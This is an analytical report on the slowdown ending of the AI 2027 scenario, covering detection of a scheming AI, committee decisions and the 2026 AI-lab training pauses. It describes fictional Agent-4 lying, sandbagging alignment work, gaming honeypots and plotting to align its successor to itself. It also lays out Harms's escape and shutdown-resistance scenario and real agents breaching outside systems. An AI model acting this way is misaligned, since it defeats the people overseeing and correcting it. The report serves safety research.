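# What the slowdown ending of AI 2027 assumes about alignment and oversight

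## The scenario and where its two endings part

*AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop, told as a story that runs from mid-2025 to about 2030. In it, a leading American company uses AI to automate its own AI research, which speeds up until the company has systems that outperform humans at every kind of mental work. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the company continues and humans lose control. In the "slowdown" ending, it pulls back, rebuilds its systems to be safer, and humans stay in charge.

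### Who wrote it, and how

Five people wrote the scenario and published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing his degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the others' text in a livelier style. The scenario reached readers well outside AI circles, including Vice President JD Vance, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

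Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021, in a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It anticipated chip export controls, $100 million training runs and models that reason in writing before they answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists some misses. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

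*AI 2027* was written in chronological order. The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI policy and technical research. This process led to the race ending, which the authors say they had not been aiming for.

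Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending after the race ending, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start. It took several attempts, and they explain in a footnote that it was harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a difficult position. The race ending is their guess at what would happen. For the slowdown ending, they assumed that humans keep control and guessed at the most likely way that could happen, but they do not recommend it as a plan.

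When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most mental work), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In the online thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the authors said that 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year for most of them.

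A commenter in the same thread objected to the method itself. Each step in a forecast like this can take much longer than expected but cannot take less than zero time, so adding up the most likely length of each step gives a shorter total than the most likely one. For example, if two delays are each most likely to be near zero but sometimes run long, their sum is most likely to be well above zero. If the authors worked this way, the story is probably somewhat too fast even as a picture of what they consider most likely.

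Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group described its timelines as slightly shorter still. Its latest update, dated 10 November 2026, is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is the runaway speed-up that follows when AI does the work of improving AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI that can fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at a little under 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the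 AI Futures Project, so the group's figure is evidently higher.

### The companies and their models

In the story, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. The Chinese government gathers the country's best researchers and nearly all of its AI chips around OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is also fictional. OpenBrain sets out the goals and rules for its models in a document called the Spec.

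AI 2027 measures the speed of research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of research with AI help produces as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growing computing power. AI help does not speed up growth in the chip supply in the short run, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

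Four OpenBrain models lead up to the split:

- Agent-1 is good at many things and especially at helping with AI research, where it gives a multiplier of 1.5 by early 2026.
- Agent-2, of January 2027, never stops training and triples the pace of algorithmic progress; China steals a copy in February.
- Agent-3, of March 2027, writes code better than the best human engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it at once.
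- Agent-4, of September 2027, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed give a multiplier of about 50.

Agent-3 also reasons differently from its predecessors. Language models of 2025 work through hard problems in a chain of thought, which is text they write before they answer or act. People can read that text and get a fair idea of what the model is doing, but it carries little information. Each word-piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one number in the model's internal calculations. Those calculations use lists of several thousand numbers. Agent-3 feeds such lists straight back into itself, which may carry over 1,000 times as much information per step. AI 2027 calls this neuralese. Humans cannot read it, and by the time of Agent-4, Agent-3 cannot read its successor's version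 either.

That leaves OpenBrain two ways to find out what a model is thinking. It can ask the model to translate and trust the answer, or it can use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings to learn what it is computing. The story's researchers are far from fully understanding networks with trillions of parameters, but they have probes. These are small classifiers that they train on a model's internal activity, using many examples of bad behaviour such as plotting against humans or planting backdoors in code. A probe then flags similar activity. AI 2027 loosely compares a probe to an EEG because it can suggest the topic of a thought but not give its content.

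### Why Agent-4 ends up misaligned

A model is misaligned when it has goals other than the ones its developers tried to train in. Agent-4 becomes misaligned because of limits on what OpenBrain can measure, not because anyone there gives it a bad goal on purpose.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. In well-defined machine learning work, OpenBrain can check whether a claim is true, so honest claims score well. Outside that area, claims that only look honest score as well as honest ones because the training process has no way to distinguish them. Perfect honesty is therefore not the best way to earn a high score, and Agent-4 finishes training with the goals that scored best.

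Agent-3 has already shown a milder form of the same problem. Early on, it flatters users, hides failures, uses statistical tricks to make weak results look better, and sometimes invents data. Honesty training makes these incidents rarer, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

AI 2027 also gives a more detailed and more speculative account of what happens inside Agent-3. OpenBrain first trains the model to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. Long training on complex tasks then erodes that character. The model's concept of honesty loosens to allow convenient phrasing, and it learns to sacrifice some honesty when a task demands it. Habits that began as means to being helpful, such as gathering information and resources or impressing people, become goals in themselves, because working out the original purpose each time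 takes effort and sometimes gets in the way.

Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through a much more intense version of this training, graded by copies of Agent-3 and of itself. Agent-3 cannot follow what Agent-4 is doing, while Agent-4 has a good sense of what looks good to Agent-3. Agent-3 was misaligned but did not scheme, whereas Agent-4 is "adversarially" misaligned, meaning that its copies collectively understand that their aims differ from OpenBrain's and scheme against the company. They aim to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. AI 2027 likens Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. Agent-4 plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec.

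The argument about what graders can check is firmer than the account of Agent-4's particular drives, which AI 2027 admits is guesswork. AI 2027 cites a real case that fits the argument, in which OpenAI researchers found models gaming the grading system during a training run. They noticed this partly because the models wrote "let's hack" in their chain of thought. AI 2027 also considers it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care about human wellbeing to some extent.

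### The slowdown ending, month by month

Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same events. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers collect several inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to govern OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which goes on to build Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain builds a different line of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4.

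| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that links the copies of Agent-4. |
| October 2027 | Researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts it down. |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain trains Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in readable English. |
| November 2027 | The President closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. |
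| November 2027 | The committee takes charge of all changes to the Spec and opens the logs of model use to all its members. |
| December 2027 | DeepCent draws level; Washington and Beijing consider a deal and do nothing. |
| January 2028 | OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned; DeepCent settles on a quick alignment method of its own. |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 surpasses top human experts at nearly every mental task; the President chooses to race China. |
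| March 2028 | The committee grants both major parties equal use of Safer-3 in the election campaign. |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence. |
| May 2028 | The President announces superhuman AI, and OpenBrain releases a smaller Safer-4 to the public. |
| June 2028 | American diplomats fail to persuade China that its new model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. |
| July 2028 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 strike a secret bargain behind a public peace treaty, with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. |
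| August 2028 | Both countries start replacing their chips with ones that run only treaty-compliant AI. |
| November 2028 | The Vice President wins a mostly fair presidential election. |
| 2029 | Robots, fusion power and new cures spread; poverty ends, and inequality soars. |
| 2030 | AI systems help to turn protests in China into a bloodless coup, elections follow, and people begin to settle the solar system. |

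All of this falls in the period that AI 2027 treats as its least certain. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. By October 2027, it relies on guesses about the strategies of systems more capable than the best humans, a task it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

The slowdown is also small. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, about four months later. Most of the gap comes from starting again with a weaker model. Agent-4 had reached a multiplier of 70, while Safer-1 manages only 20, and OpenBrain doesn't have a model that roughly matches Agent-4's October level until Safer-2 in January. Progress then speeds up, helped by the computing power of OpenBrain's former competitors, and by February Safer-3 has a multiplier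 of 200. OpenBrain never stops training new models. Four months is also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. AI 2027 says that the climb during 2027 from automating a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than it depicts.

For humans to remain in control at the end of it, six things have to happen, in this order:

1. OpenBrain catches an AI that is hiding its aims.
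2. A divided committee acts on a leaked memo and votes to slow down.
3. A model whose reasoning people can read takes the place of one whose reasoning they cannot.
4. Each new model helps to align the next, up to superintelligence.
5. The United States holds off China and then makes a deal with it.
6. The people who control the AI do not use it to seize power.

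## Catching an AI that hides its aims

OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in two stages. In September 2027, its safety researchers have three clues that Agent-4 is scheming, and each has an innocent explanation. In October, after the Oversight Committee votes to slow down, the researchers can question Agent-4 under much better conditions, and its answers give them enough evidence to shut it down. The company therefore has to make the difficult decision to slow down while its evidence is weak, because it can only collect strong evidence afterward.

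### Three clues before the vote

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has learned very little from its ordinary safety tests by September. Agent-3 runs the tests, and many are honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Agent-4 recognises the honeypots because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it behaves well in them. Working out piece by piece what Agent-4's network computes is too hard, even for Agent-3, so the clues come from less direct methods.

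One test in AI 2027 is to add "noise", or random disturbance, to copies of Agent-4. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it makes Agent-4 better at some alignment tasks, though not at most other tasks. It is almost as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage alignment work and the noise disrupted the sabotage. But AI researchers often see odd results they can't explain, such as a strange prompt that works better than a sensible one. OpenBrain is also lucky to get this clue. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that Agent-4 expected a test like this and tried to spoil the comparison, but guessed wrong about which tasks the researchers would use.

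Real researchers have tried this test on models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, first released in December 2024, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) added noise of varying strength to models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Models that were not sandbagging got worse in a predictable way, while sandbagging models sometimes improved.

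The effect was much weaker in a later, harder test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 (± 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (± 0.076) on tasks where it performed well. It was typically about 2 in models merely instructed to underperform. The gap between 1.094 and 1.038 is statistically significant, but the two ranges overlap so much that an investigator could infer almost nothing about a single model from a ratio of, say, 1.06. Even an honest model should show some improvement, because the method picks the best of several noisy runs.

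Another clue comes from OpenBrain's probes, which show copies of Agent-4 often thinking about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4's alignment research could explain this, since that work requires thinking about deception. But some copies have these thoughts while doing unrelated work, which is harder to explain. The probes also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm so far is false.

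The last clue comes from "model organisms", which are models that OpenBrain trains to misbehave so that it has known cases to study. They give reasonably clear evidence that OpenBrain's safety training wouldn't stop a model from scheming and that its tests wouldn't detect it. Agent-4's good test results are therefore no reason to trust it, because a schemer would have passed too, though this doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

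The concerned researchers gather the clues in their memo. Their colleagues reply that probes and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) both produce false alarms, and that a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm anyway while Agent-3 watches it inside secure datacenters. The second reply is weak even within the story, because Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is much smarter than the Agent-3 copies that read every line of code. Monitoring what happens inside Agent-4 also takes a lot of computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that a company devoting 1% of its computing power to a monitor that needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to run could check only a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

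### How much a firing probe proves

A calculation with numbers invented for this report shows why reasonable people at OpenBrain could disagree about the probes. Suppose that before looking at the probes, the researchers think Agent-4 has a 30% chance of being misaligned. Suppose also that the probes fire in 90% of misaligned models and 40% of aligned ones.

Suppose there are 100 models in Agent-4's position, 30 misaligned and 70 aligned. The probes fire in 27 of the misaligned models and 28 of the aligned ones, so 27 of the 55 models that set them off, or about 49%, are misaligned. The alarm therefore raises the researchers' estimate that Agent-4 is misaligned from 30% to roughly even odds, even though the probes catch nine out of ten misaligned models.

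Reducing false alarms makes a large difference:

| Share of aligned models in which the probes fire | False alarms among 70 aligned models | Chance that a model is misaligned if the probes fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 28 | 49% |
| 10% | 7 | 79% |
| 2% | 1.4 | 95% |

If the noise test were as informative as the original probes and fully independent of them, the two together would raise the estimate to about 68%. They are probably not independent, because both partly concern alignment work, which could be unusual for innocent reasons. The finding from the model organisms means that OpenBrain shouldn't lower the 30% estimate because of clean safety tests, but it doesn't directly raise that estimate.

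The table holds the probes' 90% detection rate fixed, which is generous. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score that triggers an alarm, but this misses more real cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents, the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. But with the alarm set to go off on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

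At these rates, a model flagged in the example above has a 92% chance of being misaligned at the 2% setting. The 1% setting lowers that to 89%, because it loses true alarms faster than false ones. An unflagged model is also more likely to be misaligned at the 1% setting (26%) than at the 2% setting (16%). Even these figures overstate the probe's accuracy, since *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn and catches per run. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting. OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working around the clock, so it would see false alarms constantly.

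### Whether probes would work on Agent-4

A common way to build a deception probe is to tell a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, show it true and false statements, and train the probe to distinguish the internal activity that each role produces. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a probe based on this kind of contrast in 2025, and later researchers have used and tested it. Researchers hope that a probe trained on simple lies told on instruction will also recognise lies that a model tells for its own reasons.

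Some recent results are encouraging. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), four kinds of probe each scored at least 0.98 at recognising politically motivated falsehoods in every model but the smallest. Their strong performance on the largest models matters because the AI under suspicion in AI 2027 is more capable than any model before it.

Training can make probes for detecting lies unreliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues on four models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When the probes were tested on material unlike what they were built on, their average score fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing, even though the training had never targeted them. Agent-4 gets its abilities from an enormous amount of similar training. OpenBrain would need to keep retesting its probes as Agent-4 changed, using examples of Agent-4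 lying where OpenBrain already knew the truth.

A probe may also respond to something other than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, including Apollo's, on a model playing characters who hold false beliefs. The paper attributes the differences between the probes mainly to their training data, which can leave a probe unable to distinguish lying from whatever else accompanied it in the examples. An OpenBrain sceptic could likewise argue that the probes used on Agent-4 may be responding to the topic of deception, or to a copy playing a schemer in a safety experiment.

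Another reason the *AgentDecept* result would be hard to apply to Agent-4 is that its method relies on text transcripts. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's internal activity as that model processed transcripts from Google's Gemini. Agent-4 does much of its thinking in neuralese, which Agent-3 can't follow.

### What happens when auditors work blind

OpenBrain's researchers can combine probes with other tools. Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test of how well people do this. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign but had habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, without retraining any of them.

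The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three benign models and missed a sandbagging model called Cedar. The probes had been right about Cedar, whose deception scores were high across many tests, a pattern no other model showed. But the probes had also fired on harmless habits in benign models, and the blue team couldn't confirm that they were measuring deception, so it didn't rely on them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leadership could easily disregard a correct warning about Agent-4 in the same way.

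The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question. If the model's score then rose sharply, it had probably been hiding ability. This exposed Cedar. Later analysis showed the method would also have restored the other sandbagger's performance, but the team ran out of time to try it on the one test where that model underperformed. Benign models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. The team finished with two correct out of five.

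Taylor and colleagues took the idea from an auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025. Anthropic's game did not include benign models designed to draw false accusations, so it was a weaker test of whether auditors can clear an innocent model. OpenBrain needs to be able to do that, because it would needlessly lose much of its lead if it shut down an honest Agent-4. The later game was limited to a few models and one blue team, and researchers had trained its sandbaggers directly to underperform. A model that began underperforming without such training might be easier or harder to catch.

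Automated auditors have a mixed record as well. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internal workings.

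Tools that looked inside the models helped with some of the easier cases, but none did as well overall as the best external tools. One of these internal tools, which pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had useful evidence but failed to use it, because it couldn't distinguish it from irrelevant information or didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. OpenBrain's task is easier in that it already has a specific suspicion, but harder in that it doesn't know whether the suspicion is right, whereas the *AuditBench* investigator knew that every model was hiding something.

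*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that audits from outside succeed more often when a model talks readily about its own bias. Its auditing agent examined 163 medical models with planted biases, and its success was closely correlated with that readiness (a correlation of 0.79). Agent-4 would try to avoid talking about its aims at all. Researchers have also trained models that evade some of these auditing methods, so an audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem.

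### Questioning Agent-4 after the vote

After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its copies share. The half a million copies can no longer exchange thoughts directly and have to write to each other in English on Slack. They also have to keep up Agent-4's earlier lies, and many invent new ones to do so. Weaker models can read all of these messages, which helps the alignment team find the lies.

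The team then trains a new lie detector on what it has found. AI companies in the story already had lie detectors but had ignored them because of false alarms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* helps explain an important advantage of the new one. If researchers build a probe from cases in which a model gives the answer it is told to give, and that answer is always true, the probe may have learned to recognise either truth or the expected answer, and those examples can't show which. The two differ only when the model lies. OpenBrain's detector is trained on real lies by the model under suspicion, so its training data includes cases where they differ. However, it includes only the lies the team caught, which may be Agent-4's clumsier ones.

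OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the project had about ten people with at least a year's experience aligning superhuman AI, and that the newcomers increase this expertise fivefold. Together they review Agent-4's interpretability research. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about this work. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the team might also make partly random changes to the copies' weights during the questioning.

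Agent-4's copies are questioned separately, as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. Suspects who tell the truth can agree without planning to because they are describing the same events, while liars have to agree on a story in advance and can't prepare every detail. Without talking to each other, the copies manage to coordinate on one simple story, that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. But the interpretability experts questioning them ask about details, and the copies contradict each other.

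There are two problems with relying on this. Copies of the same model think alike, so they may invent the same lie independently, and the "too complicated" story shows that they sometimes do. Honest language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so a contradiction is not proof of a lie. It helps that the questions are about interpretability techniques, which the researchers can test. Real experiments also give some support for asking follow-up questions. In *Telling FIBS*, every probe became better at detecting lies in the larger Qwen models when the researchers added a follow-up prompt and compared the scores.

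The alignment team runs the new detector over Agent-4's earlier statements and finds that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability. Humans can understand its methods with effort, but Agent-4 kept them secret so that it could use them to align its successor to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that OpenBrain's leadership needs this much evidence, and that most people would have needed far less.

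The interrogation is the most convincing part of the detection story because it produces evidence that would look quite different if Agent-4 were honest. It depends on things OpenBrain didn't have in September, including the locked memory, the extra experts and the time to use them.

### Whether Agent-4 would wait

In a footnote to the line "It gets caught", Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "very plausible" that such scheming would go unnoticed. Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work, and a real company might put much less effort or expertise into the search than OpenBrain does. In the story, Agent-4 sabotages some tasks and lies about some research, but it may be able to align its successor to itself while doing less that looks suspicious.

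The story also assumes that Agent-4 stays in the datacenter meanwhile. According to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain will trust Agent-4 with more and more work, including the design of Agent-5, as long as it appears aligned. An escape would risk that position, because somebody would probably notice eventually. Kokotajlo and Lifland also list reasons they could be wrong. Agent-4 might struggle to align a successor to itself. It might expect only a mild response if caught, because the race with China would leave OpenBrain little time for a thorough one. Copies outside the datacenter could also act faster, without human approval.

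In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views and not the institute's, Max Harms argues that Agent-4 would act before OpenBrain could, because it will have read *AI 2027* and will know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to take control of the machines it runs on, prepare countermeasures that a shutdown would trigger, and escape its datacenters as a precaution. If a scandal over misalignment then led OpenBrain to shut it down, he expects it to campaign for legal personhood, and thinks that countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it in return for its help. Harms, who says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", also doubts that the clues would prompt action. He expects many warnings, all ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore them.

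The two sides largely agree about what Agent-4 could do. In a footnote to the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that it could more likely than not find flaws in OpenBrain's servers and take control of some of them. The two sides disagree about whether trying would be worth the risk. If Agent-4 thinks a shutdown is unlikely, waiting makes sense, and in the race ending it works. In the slowdown ending the same gamble fails and OpenBrain catches Agent-4, but that doesn't show that waiting was foolish. Agent-4 could also prepare for failure while it waits. Harms's strongest point is about these preparations, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument against an open escape doesn't rule out preparing quietly.

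The authors' argument is also much weaker after the vote. Agent-4 then knows that OpenBrain suspects it and may never let it design Agent-5, so it has much less to gain from behaving well. In *AI 2027*, it keeps mostly to its assigned tasks because humans are watching more closely and its copies can no longer coordinate easily. That is plausible unless Agent-4 has prepared in advance, in which case locking the shared memory may come too late. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a later scenario in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. It lists the shutdown of Agent-4 as one of its main departures from the slowdown ending.

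## A leaked memo and a six-to-four vote

The slowdown ending depends on people in power acting on weak evidence. In *AI 2027*, a leak to a newspaper makes the issue public, and the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the race ending, the same committee votes 6–4 against slowing down after the same leak, so the leak alone isn't enough to make OpenBrain slow down.

### From the memo to the committee

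After the memo circulates inside OpenBrain in September 2027, the safety team asks the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. The team wants to bring back Agent-3 and have it design a new system that people can understand and trust, even if that system is less capable. The leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

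A whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times in October, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The article reports that Agent-4 has extreme abilities in bioweapons and persuasion and could do most white-collar jobs. People already distrust AI, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots feed the backlash. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

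None of this stops the project. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that they expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The decision falls to the White House, which is worried about misalignment, the power of a private company and job losses. It expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest intensely.

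The leak is less likely than *AI 2027* makes it seem. In the scenario, only about 200 employees and 50 officials know about OpenBrain's best models in early 2027, and only ten of those employees work on alignment. In May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. By August, the White House is wiretapping employees to find spies. Anyone who leaked a safety memo in October would have to assume that investigators could identify them quickly.

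### The arguments put to the committee

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely.

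The case for stopping looks weak because the downside is much easier to see than the benefit. Everyone on the committee understands what it means to lose a two-month lead, but nobody can show them a clear act of sabotage by Agent-4.

But the committee can have good reason to stop without proof. Suppose a member thinks there is a 50% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a 50% chance that a misaligned Agent-4 would take over if left in use. Continuing then carries a 25% risk of takeover. If slowing down would remove that risk but make a Chinese victory 40 percentage points more likely, it is the better choice if the member thinks a Chinese victory would be less than 25/40, or about 60%, as bad as a takeover. If the chance of misalignment is only 10%, the threshold drops to about 13%.

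These numbers are made up, but they show how a committee could split 6–4 while agreeing about the evidence. A member who considers Chinese control of superintelligence nearly as bad as AI control would vote to continue even if the odds were fifty-fifty. Better probes might not change that member's vote.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. The memo's evidence from model organisms counts against this plan because it gives little reason to trust either the training or the tests.

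In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, such as changing the Spec and doing a little retraining, and the warning signs go away. Its leaders think the fixes worked, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before and has become more cautious.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down because of immense public pressure and its members' own fears of misalignment. But the race ending has the same article and backlash. Two of the ten committee members would have to change sides to turn one result into the other, and the story describes no event that would change their minds. The authors think slowing down is the better choice. Axios reported in July 2026 that their group had since gone much further and called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

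### Harms's doubts about the people in charge

In an essay for MIRI, Max Harms predicts that leaders will learn to ignore ambiguous alarms, and he thinks the newspaper article would have less effect than the story supposes. He expects many respected people to call the Times alarmist, OpenBrain's publicists to offer a calmer account, and other news to compete for attention. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak. Harms infers that the vast majority still don't take it seriously.

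Harms also doubts that leaders who did listen would draw the right conclusion. In his experience, how much people worry about misalignment depends heavily on what they already believed. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are used to leading humans, so he expects them to think "we just need better oversight" rather than that they need a fundamentally different kind of mind. He says he does not hold this disagreement firmly, because people who think more like engineers, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, could influence them.

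This second objection is the more serious one for the slowdown ending. A committee that wanted better oversight would choose the chief executive's compromise, which leads to the scenario's race ending. To reach the slowdown ending, the committee has to accept a weaker model and months of lost progress.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, which partly tested these predictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe how the companies responded. OpenAI paused training again in September, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) and The Straits Times covered in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI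 training after security overhaul* (2026). Much of the paused training was reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| Incident | Who disclosed it | What the company paused | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July: OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face reported the attack; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned training run | OpenAI restarted work case by case; on 18 August the largest run and many jobs involving its new model Astra were still on hold |
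| Reported in July and August: Claude models gain access to real systems during security tests | Anthropic reported three cases; the UK AI Security Institute reported another | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | By 31 August the tests and most training had resumed; some high-risk training had not |
| September: an OpenAI research model exploits a configuration error to reach the internet | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |

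These disclosures came from the companies themselves, a victim, and a government institute running its own test, and none involved a leaker. In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt.

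In *AI 2027*, the public could learn about the clues in OpenBrain's memo only if an insider leaked them. Agent-4 had attacked nobody outside the company, so no victim could report it. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release and used Agent-4 only internally, so the promise did not cover Agent-4.

The real companies also had much better evidence than OpenBrain does, because their agents had demonstrably entered other people's systems. Even so, the pauses were partial and lasted between 11 days and several weeks. OpenAI later wrote that its first pause "did not halt all research". When work resumed, the main changes were stronger sandboxes (closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach), closer monitoring and further alignment training.

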